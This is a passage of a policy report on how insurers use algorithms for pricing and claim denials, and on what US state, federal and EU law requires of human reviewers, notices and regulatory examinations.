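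Neither argument refutes the complaint. A variable that regulators approved for estimating risk can also help predict who will tolerate a high price. And an insurer's total revenue stays the same if it overcharges one customer by $100 and undercharges another by $100.

A similar dispute followed in California, where the state's insurance department and the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog alleged that Allstate had overcharged loyal customers by $1 billion. Their filings became public in 2022. According to Consumer Watchdog, Allstate said it had never used price optimization in California.

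Researchers can also study the prices people pay. In *Pricing Protection*, a more recent working paper, Blonz, Hossain and Weill linked about 70 million home insurance policies to mortgage records. They found that homeowners with low credit scores paid 24% more than those with high scores for identical coverage, and that the link between credit scores and prices weakened considerably when Washington state banned the use of credit information. Insurers reply that credit history predicts claims. Researchers would need data on claims as well as prices to determine whether a 24% difference is too much.

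### Reasons a customer receives

If credit information raises a customer's premium, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the insurer to send an adverse action notice. In it, the insurer must name the credit bureau that supplied the information, state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and tell the customer how to get a free copy of the credit report and dispute errors. Many states also require the insurer to list up to four main reasons for the decision.

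Not everyone who pays more because of credit gets a notice. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a first quote counts as an increase only if the customer would have paid less if the insurer had ignored her credit. If an insurer multiplies expected claims by 0.80 for excellent credit and 1.00 for average credit, a customer with average credit pays 25% more before expenses than one with excellent credit. Federal law does not require a notice in this case, because average credit is the baseline for comparison.

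Suppose the woman does get a notice, with the reason code "short credit history". Her late husband held all their accounts, and she opened her first one at 74. The code and the bureau's record are both accurate, so she has nothing to dispute. She cannot tell whether her short history cost her $10 or $186, whether it makes her more likely to have an accident, or whether the insurer also raised her price for a reason unrelated to credit. The bureau does not know how the insurer used her record, and the insurer may not know how its vendor's model calculated the score.

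Many states let customers ask for an exception if a major event, such as a spouse's death or a serious illness, has damaged their credit. Someone at the insurer then considers the case, which is about as close as car insurance pricing comes to human review. But customers have to know that they can ask, and a widow who lacked a credit history long before her husband died may not qualify, because his death didn't cause the problem.

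Credit law is stricter about vague reasons. The rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender that turns someone down to give specific reasons, and it cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. These rules cover loans, so they do not help someone who objects to an insurance premium. In November 2025 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the principle that a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects from its lending rules. Lenders would then have less incentive to test their models for such effects, but they would still have to give reasons when they turn someone down.

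People buying things other than insurance may learn even less. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses, but not insurers, to display a sentence telling customers that an algorithm set the price using their personal data. The businesses do not have to say which data they used or how much it changed the price.

A notice is more useful if it tells customers what they could change. Colorado requires property insurers to tell customers every year about their wildfire risk scores and about discounts for reducing that risk, according to AAIS's *Colorado Issues Amended Bulletin Regarding Certain Written Notices* (2026). A homeowner who learns that clearing brush would earn a discount can act on that without understanding the wildfire model.

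### Duties to test in Colorado, New York and Europe

A customer cannot tell from her own notice whether an insurer overcharges one racial group. According to Government Technology, a 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly, including through their data systems, by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. It also requires insurers to show how they test for such discrimination. The state applied its detailed rules to life insurers first and extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025.

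The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) covers insurers that use outside data such as credit scores, purchasing habits and telematics. They must keep an inventory of their models with version numbers, monitor how well the models perform, and take responsibility for models they buy from vendors. An officer must sign an annual report, and an insurer that cannot confirm compliance must submit a plan to correct the problem. Customers must receive the information they need "to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision. The regulation does not define the phrase, but an explanation such as "short credit history" would hardly qualify if the customer cannot do anything about it.

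The regulation requires a system for finding racial discrimination, but Colorado had still not adopted testing standards when it reissued a bulletin on June 10, 2026, five years after the law passed. In 2023 the state proposed annual tests for life insurers that would have compared applicants by race and ethnicity, according to Mondaq. Insurers generally don't record race, so the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* included a section on estimating it. Because the state has no testing standards, life, car and health insurers don't have to describe any such tests in their annual reports, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, so an insurer can file a complete report without showing whether its prices discriminate.

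Colorado has also replaced its general AI law. President Trump criticized the original in an executive order in December 2025, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit against it. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) reports that the new version drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It gives people a right to correct their data and request human review after an adverse decision, but treats insurers covered by the 2021 insurance law as already compliant, so a car insurance customer probably gains little. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

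In July 2024, New York's insurance department issued guidance, Circular Letter No. 7, instead of a detailed regulation. Alston & Bird (2024) describe a documented assessment in three steps. An insurer first checks whether its data or model affects a protected group disproportionately. If so, it needs a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Even with one, it must look for an alternative that would meet its business needs with less unequal effects. The department also tells insurers to give customers specific reasons, and does not accept a vendor's secrecy as an excuse for vague ones. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats the letter as a signal of what the department intends to enforce.

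*Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025), from the European Union's insurance authority, EIOPA, explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. The opinion matters most for products such as car insurance, because the EU AI Act has separate rules for pricing life and health insurance. According to DLA Piper (2025), insurers remain responsible for systems they buy and should use contract terms, audits or tests to compensate when a supplier will not reveal how its system works. The opinion creates no new rules, and EIOPA plans to review two years after publication how consistently supervisors apply the existing ones (GRC Report, *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector*).

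The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) agreed that supervision should be proportionate to the insurer's size and complexity and to the effect on customers. It also wanted EIOPA to clarify that certain traditional methods fall outside the definition of AI. That would spare insurers some paperwork, but a customer who pays too much because of a badly chosen factor is harmed equally whether the price came from a traditional regression or an AI model.

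### Accuracy, fairness and simplicity

New York's test is hard to apply because a score can be accurate for everyone and still raise one group's average price. Suppose drivers with good credit cost an insurer $500 a year in claims and drivers with poor credit cost $800, whatever their race. If 20% of drivers in group A and 50% in group B have poor credit, and everyone pays their expected cost, the average price is $560 in group A and $650 in group B.

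If the groups are the same size, the insurer could ignore credit and charge everyone $605. The groups' averages would then be equal and the tariff would be simpler. But a driver in group B with good credit would pay $105 more than she costs, partly to subsidise drivers in group A with poor credit. A competitor that still used credit could offer her a lower price, and the first insurer would be left with the more expensive customers. Only a rule that applies to all insurers prevents this, which is one argument for bans on credit scoring in car insurance, such as those in California and Massachusetts.

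In *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), the Federal Trade Commission found that the scores predicted car insurance claims, and that using them raised the average predicted risk of Black drivers by 10% and of Hispanic drivers by 4.2%. More data about accidents cannot settle whether insurers should charge each person her own expected cost or give up some accuracy to avoid passing on the effects of past discrimination in lending and employment.

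Sometimes an insurer can avoid part of the conflict by finding a better input. If drivers with poor credit cost more to insure mainly because they drive further, measured mileage could replace the credit score and reduce the difference between the groups. An odometer reading would keep the tariff readable. A telematics score might predict claims even better, but it would bring back a vendor's model whose inputs the regulator cannot easily obtain.

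The argument for accepting opaque pricing models is that regulators can test the prices they produce. The Markup's reporters found the pattern by comparing prices, without seeing Allstate's retention models. A regulator with a working premium calculator, which the NAIC recommends for complex models, could enter thousands of invented customers in pairs that differ in only one respect. If two customers with the same risk characteristics but different current premiums got different new prices, the regulator would have good evidence of price optimization.

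However, the Markup succeeded because Allstate's filing listed the indicated premiums next to the proposed ones, and insurers usually keep such details confidential. Regulators can also find only the problems they test for, and Colorado has not yet specified a test. With a readable tariff, a regulator or journalist can notice a strange line without having suspected it beforehand. If regulators allow opaque models on the condition that the results are tested, they need to require the tests and obtain the customer-level prices and claims before the models go into use.

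Even then, good average results would not show whether the woman's own price is based on a mistake. But the insurer could run its model again, changing only her insurance score to an average one, and tell her that her premium would be $186 lower. Unlike a Shapley value, this figure would be an actual price difference, and calculating it would take no more work than another quote. She could then decide whether to check her credit report or ask for an exception. Someone would still have to compare the $186 with the claims of thousands of other drivers to find out whether it is a fair charge for a short credit history.

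## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Testing software cannot show whether a physician read a patient's chart, so lawmakers who want a person to make the decision have to write rules for that person. These rules can cover the reviewer's qualifications, the facts they must consider, their independence from the software, their authority to override it, the record they must leave, and what the organisation must tell the patient, though few laws cover all six.

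### Medicare Advantage

If a Medicare Advantage insurer expects to deny a request as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review it first. The insurer can approve a request without involving a clinician. The reviewer needs an unrestricted licence and sufficient expertise, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria, according to the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*. In the Federal Register (2023), CMS noted that it had heard complaints about insurers' clinicians denying care in fields where they had no expertise.

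The reviewer must consider the patient's medical history, her doctors' recommendations and the clinical notes. CMS's February 2024 memo to insurers, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*, applies these rules to software. Algorithms may assist with coverage decisions, but a tool that decides from a large dataset instead of the patient's own circumstances would break the rules. In one of the memo's examples, an algorithm predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The insurer cannot end her coverage based on that prediction alone. It must reassess her before sending the notice that ends coverage, and can stop paying only if she no longer needs that level of care.

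An insurer would clearly violate this if it stopped paying on day 17 because the forecast was 16.6 days, but not if it used the forecast to schedule a fresh assessment for day 15 and then actually assessed the patient. UnitedHealth describes its practice in roughly the second way in the Lokken case, so the memo would not settle that dispute even if the court were applying Medicare's rules.

The memo also restricts changes to coverage criteria. Insurers can add their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, they must publish them, and CMS does not allow AI to shift them over time. If a model trained on past decisions recommends ending coverage for anyone who can walk 50 feet, and the published criteria mention no such distance, a denial on that ground would apply an unpublished rule, even if a physician signed it. Such patterns are rarely this plain in a model's output, and a reviewer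 who sees only "recommend denial" might apply the unpublished rule without knowing it.

If the patient asks for a fast independent review, the insurer has to prove that ending her coverage was correct. An insurer with only a forecast on file should lose, which makes this one of the strongest protections in the rules, although it helps only patients who appeal.

The rules are weaker on the reviewer's independence. They forbid an insurer to rely on the forecast alone, but a medical director can satisfy that requirement by reading the forecast first and then finding a line in the chart that supports it. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva's complaint that the 2023 rule behind the memo does not specify how much independence a reviewer needs to override a model, or how much insurers must reveal about the model's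 design, inputs and testing.

KFF reports that CMS proposed further rules in 2024 on bias in Medicare Advantage insurers' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not finalise them. That leaves the memo's advice to check a tool for bias before using it, and the general ban on discrimination in health care. Federal rules for Medicaid managed care require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any denial, but do not mention AI.

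### California and Arizona

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) goes further than the federal rules by forbidding software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity and by specifying what a human reviewer must do. Software may approve a request, but any other decision must be made by a licensed physician or other professional competent in the relevant clinical issues. That reviewer must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

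The patient must receive a clear written explanation, with the criteria and clinical reasons. Her doctor must receive the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial. The direct number is a practical check on rushed review, because a physician who signed fifty denials in an hour would find it hard to answer questions about one of them the next morning.

The law also requires the insurer to review the tool's performance periodically and open the tool to state inspection. The software must not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to the patient, a condition so broad that it is hard to apply, since any mistaken recommendation could cause harm. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats the condition without defining it.

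The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any denial of a claim or prior authorization request on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The law does not mention AI and would apply equally to a nurse's summary or a checklist.

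The Arizona Legislature had removed two stronger provisions from an earlier version. One would have banned the use of AI to deny care on medical grounds. The other would have made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to deny a claim without individually reviewing it, giving her a personal reason to refuse to sign denials in bulk. The earlier version also required her to review each claim, while the final one requires her to review "the denial". A court might treat the two as equivalent, but an insurer could argue that reviewing a proposed denial requires less work than assessing the claim from scratch.

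### The laws of 2026

Several more states passed laws in 2026. The table draws on two summaries, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Details of Washington's law come from PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, and details of Minnesota's come from the Minnesota Medical Association's *Key MMA Priorities Signed into Law by Gov. Walz* (2026). Two of the laws address downcoding, which means paying a claim as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service.

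| State | Start date | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | June 1, 2026 | Insurers report denials every quarter, including whether they used AI |
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | A clinician decides on denials after considering the patient's history, her provider's recommendation and her circumstances; insurers report AI-aided denials |
| Indiana | July 1, 2026 | No downcoding on the basis of AI alone unless a professional reviews the medical record |
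| Iowa | July 1, 2026 | A qualified reviewer makes the final decision to deny; the written explanation names the criteria |
| Alabama | October 1, 2026 | AI-assisted decisions reflect the patient's own history; insurers certify their safeguards every year |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | A professional reviews each medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it; insurers audit accuracy |
| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves each denial |
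| Utah | January 1, 2027 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment; insurers disclose their use of AI |
| Illinois | January 1, 2028 | A person reviews each downcoding decision |
| Minnesota | Signed May 27, 2026 | A Minnesota-licensed physician in the same or a closely related specialty issues each denial |

Minnesota's requirement is strict enough that a medical director trained in paediatrics could not review a nursing home stay that a geriatrician had ordered. In the experiments on diagnosis, non-specialists agreed with wrong AI output more often than specialists did, so a matching specialty may well help reviewers catch errors, though nobody seems to have tested this on coverage decisions.

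Maryland's reports could fill a gap in the evidence, because national counts of denials do not record whether insurers used software. But a higher denial rate for AI-assisted decisions would not prove that AI caused the difference. An insurer that uses software to approve the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones on would produce the same pattern.

Most of these laws cover only decisions about medical necessity. KFF notes that they may not apply to administrative decisions, such as refusing a treatment that the policy excludes. Likewise, if software overlooks a therapy note and the insurer denies the request for lack of documentation, the insurer may argue that no physician had to review the denial. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a clinician to check any finding that medical records are missing.

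### When a signature counts as a review

A reviewer can give a required signature without really reviewing the decision. *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026), which proposes liability for procedural bad faith, criticizes state laws for generally not specifying how much a reviewer may rely on the software before her review becomes nominal. Schwarcz made a similar point in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, adding that people tend to become lazy over time and approve whatever the computer suggests.

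The objection is strongest against laws that only forbid AI to be the "sole" basis of a denial, because a reviewer who glances at a denial and signs it arguably complies. It is weaker against California's law, which requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history. A physician who signs denials in batches without opening the files has not done so and would break the law, whatever the software did beforehand. Arizona's law uses the word "individually", which rules out signing in batches even more plainly.

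Utah's law comes closest to a direct answer. As Silverboard and colleagues describe it, the professional must use her own medical judgment, separate from the AI's recommendation and not dictated by it. A physician who opens every file but always defers to the software would not meet this requirement. It will be hard to enforce, because her agreement with a recommendation looks the same whether or not she thought about it.

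None of these laws sets a minimum review time, requires the reviewer to see the full record before the software's recommendation, or requires the insurer to measure how often the reviewer catches errors. A medical director could read a software summary that recommends denial, spend 90 seconds on the chart, find a note that the patient walked to the bathroom, and agree. She would have reviewed the case individually, considered at least part of the history and used a second source, and she could believe the judgment was her own. But if the software selected the notes she saw, she may not have had the information to decide differently.

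A minimum review time would be easy to evade and would waste time on simple cases. Schwarcz suggests that courts and regulators should ask whether an insurer designed the process so that the reviewer could realistically do anything except agree. This test is better, but it requires evidence about workloads, targets and the order in which information appears on screen, which a statute cannot supply.

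### Employer health plans

Two women in Phoenix could carry cards with the same insurer's logo and have different rights. If the first woman's employer buys a policy, the insurer pays for her care and must follow Arizona's law. The second woman's plan is self-insured, which means her employer pays for care out of its own funds and hires the insurer only to process claims.

The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans. It exempts state laws that regulate insurance, but states may not treat a self-insured plan as an insurer. Arizona can therefore regulate the policy the first employer bought, but not the second employer's plan. KFF reports that most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, and that ERISA would probably override state AI laws that relate to their claims.

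These workers still have a federal right under ERISA to a "full and fair" review of denied claims, though the Labor Department has not explained what that means when an insurer uses AI. The department's older claims regulations require that someone other than the first decision-maker or her subordinate decide an appeal, without deferring to the first decision. If the case depends on medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a suitably trained professional. The employee can also ask for any documents generated in making the decision, even if nobody relied on them. These should include any forecast the software produced for the employee's case.

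Regulations under the Affordable Care Act bar employer plans and individual health insurers from hiring, paying, promoting or dismissing the people who decide claims based on how likely they are to support denials. Most of the new state AI laws lack this protection. The rule might not cover a target for the length of nursing home stays, since such a target doesn't mention denials, but it is meant to let reviewers disagree without losing their jobs.

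Enforcement has been limited. KFF describes one Labor Department case against a large claims administrator that had allegedly denied claims automatically and in bulk without assessing each patient's medical need. The settlement set up a fund to compensate people for improper denials. In 2025, many insurers made a voluntary pledge to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues.

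### Software that advises clinicians

The law rarely specifies how a doctor must review a sepsis alert, beyond requiring the ordinary standard of care. Most of the specific rules apply to the software's developer or the hospital.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, comes closest to addressing a health professional's review of software recommendations. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must also support a health professional's decisions and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not have to rely primarily on them.

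In its guidance, the FDA asks developers to explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used, how they tested it and what patient information is missing. In the 2022 version, the agency treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as outside the exemption. In January 2026 it said it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance is not binding, but developers can use it to judge when the agency is likely to intervene.

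Whether a nurse can review the basis of an opaque model's output depends on what "basis" means. The second Epic Sepsis Model adds up the results of many small decision trees, and no nurse can follow that sum. She can look at the temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results that went into it and decide whether they suggest sepsis, so she can review the basis if it means the clinical evidence rather than the calculation. Urgency can also prevent review, as the FDA has long recognised, because someone with minutes to act may not have time for it.

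The FDA's test also covers only whether the software makes a review possible, so a developer can meet it with a clear screen that doctors never read. In the experiments, clinicians with enough time and information still accepted many wrong recommendations. Meeting the test is therefore weak evidence that anyone will catch an error.

The FDA is unlikely to examine insurers' forecasts, because its authority covers software for diagnosing or treating patients. Congress also exempted administrative software, including programs that analyse past claims to predict the use of services.

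Since January 2025, federal rules have required developers of certified health record systems to give users access to 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supply as part of the system, including what it predicts, what data it was trained on and how well it performed in tests. A nurse is unlikely to read these during a shift, but a hospital committee could use them when deciding whether to buy a tool. A plain statement that a score predicts cost might have led someone to question the programme that chose patients for extra care by their expected spending. In December 2025 the federal health technology office proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider deregulation.

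A separate federal rule bars health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support patient care decisions. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The California Department of Insurance notes that the federal health department counts prior authorization tools as patient care decision support, so the rule applies to insurers as well as hospitals.

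The care-management score disadvantaged Black patients even though it did not use race as an input, so checking the inputs for race would not have revealed the problem. The general ban on discrimination could apply to such a score, but someone would first have to compare its results by race. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider regulation's protections for gender identity, but it did not remove the duty to look for other kinds of discrimination.

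### Europe

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. American insurance customers mostly lack this right. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

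A decision does not fall outside Article 22 just because a person signs it. In their 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by inventing human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not legislation, but they distinguish a review from a signature more clearly than most American laws do.

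The EU's Court of Justice extended the article in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient.

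By the same reasoning, a company that sold length-of-stay forecasts to a European insurer might be responsible for an automated decision, even if the insurer's own physicians signed the denials. A court would need to know how strongly the physicians relied on the forecasts.

In February 2025 the court explained what a person can find out about such a decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

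This is a counterfactual about the model, like the driver's $186, and does not justify how the company treated the woman's data. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two interests. The Lokken plaintiffs, by contrast, had to persuade a judge that the source code was relevant to their claim, and failed.

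The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Its list of high-risk uses does not include car insurance or software that a private insurer uses only to decide claims. Medical software can qualify as high-risk separately if it is a medical device that needs outside certification.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 86 entitles anyone seriously affected by a decision to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the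 decision. This right covers the listed uses, such as health insurance pricing, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

The Act requires human oversight of a health insurance pricing system, but not a human decision for every customer, so an overseer could examine the model as a whole without reviewing individual prices. A customer with an unusual illness might therefore receive a price from a well-supervised system without anyone considering her case. She would have to rely on the GDPR to ask for a person to consider it.

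The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for medical devices. The European Commission has also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a company can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

### Six requirements compared

A dash in the table means the main provisions set no specific requirement on that point. Other laws may still apply, such as general record-keeping laws.

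| Rule | Qualification | Individual facts | Independence from output | Power to decide otherwise | Record | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Licensed, with sufficient expertise | History, doctors' recommendations, notes | Forecast alone cannot end care | – | – | Specific reasons |
| California | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | History, provider's recommendation, circumstances | Software may not deny or supplant clinicians | – | Written policies; tool open to inspection | Clinical reasons; reviewer's name to the doctor |
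| Arizona | Medical director | Individual review | Independent judgment; no sole reliance on any source | – | – | – |
| Employer plans (ERISA and related rules) | Trained professional consulted on medical appeals | Everything the employee submits | New decision-maker on appeal, with no deference | Pay and promotion cannot reward support for denials | Employee can obtain relevant documents | Specific reasons and plan terms |
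| FDA guidance | Health professional | Relevant patient data and known gaps | Can review the basis; need not rely primarily on output | – | – | – |
| GDPR and guidelines | Competent person | All relevant data | More than token involvement | Authority to change the decision | Organisation documents the human role | Logic involved and consequences |
| EU AI Act | Competence and training | – | Awareness of automation bias | Can disregard or reverse the output | Logs for at least six months | Use of AI; explanation on request |

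The American rules are most detailed about a reviewer's qualifications and the facts she must consider. They are much less detailed about her power to disagree and the record of her work. An insurer could follow most of these laws without keeping a record that shows whether its reviews were real.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Some of the state laws may not last. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 criticised Colorado's general AI law. It also called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and for limits on some federal funding to states that keep them. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard, told KFF Health News that the order may be unconstitutional, because the power to override state law generally belongs to Congress. Congress had twice considered barring states from regulating AI and declined both times.

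The White House has since asked Congress to try again. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommends a law that would override "cumbersome" state AI rules but let states keep enforcing general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. As KFF noted in May 2026, the framework gives few details and does not specifically address insurance claims. Later that month, Silverboard and colleagues reported that Congress still had not passed a significant law on AI in health care.

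Insurers have a reasonable argument for national rules. A company that operates in ten states may have to produce ten kinds of report about the same software. The trade association AHIP wants a consistent national approach, and Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of rules takes time away from getting patients the right care. A federal law could also protect workers in self-insured plans, which states cannot regulate. But a federal law that only removed state requirements would leave many patients without those protections. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said the real choice at present was between state regulation and none.

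Whether a new federal AI law would displace state rules could depend on how each state worded its law. The federal McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 prevents an act of Congress from overriding state insurance regulation unless that act specifically relates to insurance. A new AI law might therefore need to mention insurance to displace rules like California's or Utah's. Arizona's law would be even harder to classify as AI regulation because it does not mention software. It requires a medical director to review each denial and use her own judgment, whether the recommendation came from a model, a nurse or a printed checklist.

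## What insurance examiners and surveys ask for

When a state requires a medical director to review each denial, its insurance department can send examiners to check whether the director does. Examiners review how an insurer treats its customers in a market conduct examination, and whether it can pay its debts in a financial examination. The insurer has to answer their questions and hand over records, usually in confidence. These examinations cover car, home and life insurers and the health policies that states regulate. They wouldn't settle most of the nursing home disputes, because states have little power over coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage or in self-insured employer plans.

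Much of what examiners ask comes from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. It writes model laws, handbooks and guidance that each state can choose to use, but it cannot make law.

### The 2023 model bulletin

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. States that issue it tell insurers to keep a written programme covering the AI systems that make or support decisions about insurance. The programme should make senior managers accountable to the board and describe how the company documents, tests and monitors its models. It should also cover systems bought from vendors, with contract terms that let the insurer audit them. The controls should be stricter where a mistake could do more harm, and should take account of how much people are involved in the final decision and how well the company can explain the result to the customer.

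The NAIC kept the word "bias" in its AI bulletin despite objections from trade groups, who said it didn't meet the legal standard that insurers use, according to AM Best's *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving 'Bias' in Text* (2023). The bulletin doesn't define the word and focuses on "adverse consumer outcomes", meaning decisions that harm a customer and break existing insurance rules.

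A bulletin explains how a regulator interprets the law, but no legislature has voted on it. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* notes that the model bulletin carries no authority. An insurer without a written AI programme hasn't necessarily broken any law, and the bulletin lets companies show compliance in other ways. But an insurer that denies claims without a reasonable investigation can violate a state's claims-handling law even if the state never issued the bulletin. The NAIC's position, quoted in Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*, is that existing laws apply whether people, algorithms or vendors make the decisions. About 24 states had adopted the bulletin by then.

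### A questionnaire for examiners

The bulletin describes what an insurer should have, but examiners also needed a common set of questions. In March 2026, twelve states, including California, Colorado, Florida and Pennsylvania, began trying out a questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Regulators later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the old name had caused confusion about the purpose of the questionnaire, which is not a certification, a rating or a new law.

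Some states used the questionnaire in examinations they had already planned, while others sent it separately. Every state could change the questions. Regulators expected ten companies to take part in the pilot, according to Hilton in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chairs the working group behind the pilot, said he believed the chosen companies would not be able to refuse.

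The questionnaire has four parts, called exhibits. Version 5.0, which drew on the first months of the pilot, appears in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a collection of documents from August.

In Exhibit A, the insurer counts its AI systems in each part of the business, such as pricing, claims and prior authorization, and the models that directly affect consumers. The second count depends partly on how the company describes each model. A system "automates" if no person is involved, "augments" if it suggests an answer to a person, and "supports" if it supplies information without suggesting a decision. Only systems that automate or augment count as having a direct effect.

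A forecast of 16.6 days shows how hard it can be to draw this line. The forecast in itself is only information about similar patients, but if managers expect staff to keep stays close to it, it works as a suggestion to stop paying on day 17. An insurer could classify the forecast as "support" and leave it out of the count, and an examiner who read only the form would not know what the managers expected. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, wanted to go further and remove the word "augment" from the description of models that affect consumers, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*. That would have left out software that recommends a denial to a physician, where automation bias matters most.

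Exhibit B covers the company's AI programme as a whole. Insurers can answer in prose or fill in a checklist with the name and page number of the document that deals with each subject. The prose version contains the main questions about human review and explanation:

| Subject | What the insurer has to discuss in version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Human involvement | Whether there is a "human in the loop", whether the system handles high volumes, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system |
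| Explanation | How it ensures "explainability and transparency" in models that recommend or make decisions |
| Testing | How, how often and how widely it tests its systems, and whether the testers are independent of the developers |
| Vendors | How it tests systems it has bought, and how it oversees outside firms that use AI in services such as claims handling |

In the February draft included in the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), the insurer only had to discuss AI with a material effect on consumers. Requests for details about people, volumes, errors and staffing came later. The question about staff cuts may be the most revealing, because an examiner can combine the answer with the number of cases to work out how much time each reviewer had.

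The question about explanation is weaker because it doesn't distinguish explaining the model from giving a reason for the decision. An insurer could truthfully answer that it calculates Shapley values for every recommended denial, even if it never gives patients a medical reason.

### Two answers about human involvement

Suppose an examiner asks a health insurer about software that reviews requests for nursing home care. The company might reply:

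> A human is in the loop for every adverse determination. Our medical directors make all final decisions under our clinical review policy. The system only supports their judgment, and our quality team resolves any errors.

This could describe a careful review or a rubber stamp. A stronger answer, also invented, would contain facts that the examiner could check:

> From January to March, the software recommended denial in 12,000 cases. Our 40 medical directors denied 10,800 and approved 1,200. They opened the medical record in 11,940 cases and spent a median of 14 minutes on each. Outside physicians then rechecked 400 randomly chosen denials and found 36 wrong. In 22 of those, the software's summary had left out a therapy note. We corrected the summary in April and tested it again. We have not cut the number of directors. We attach the logs, the 400 files and the test results.

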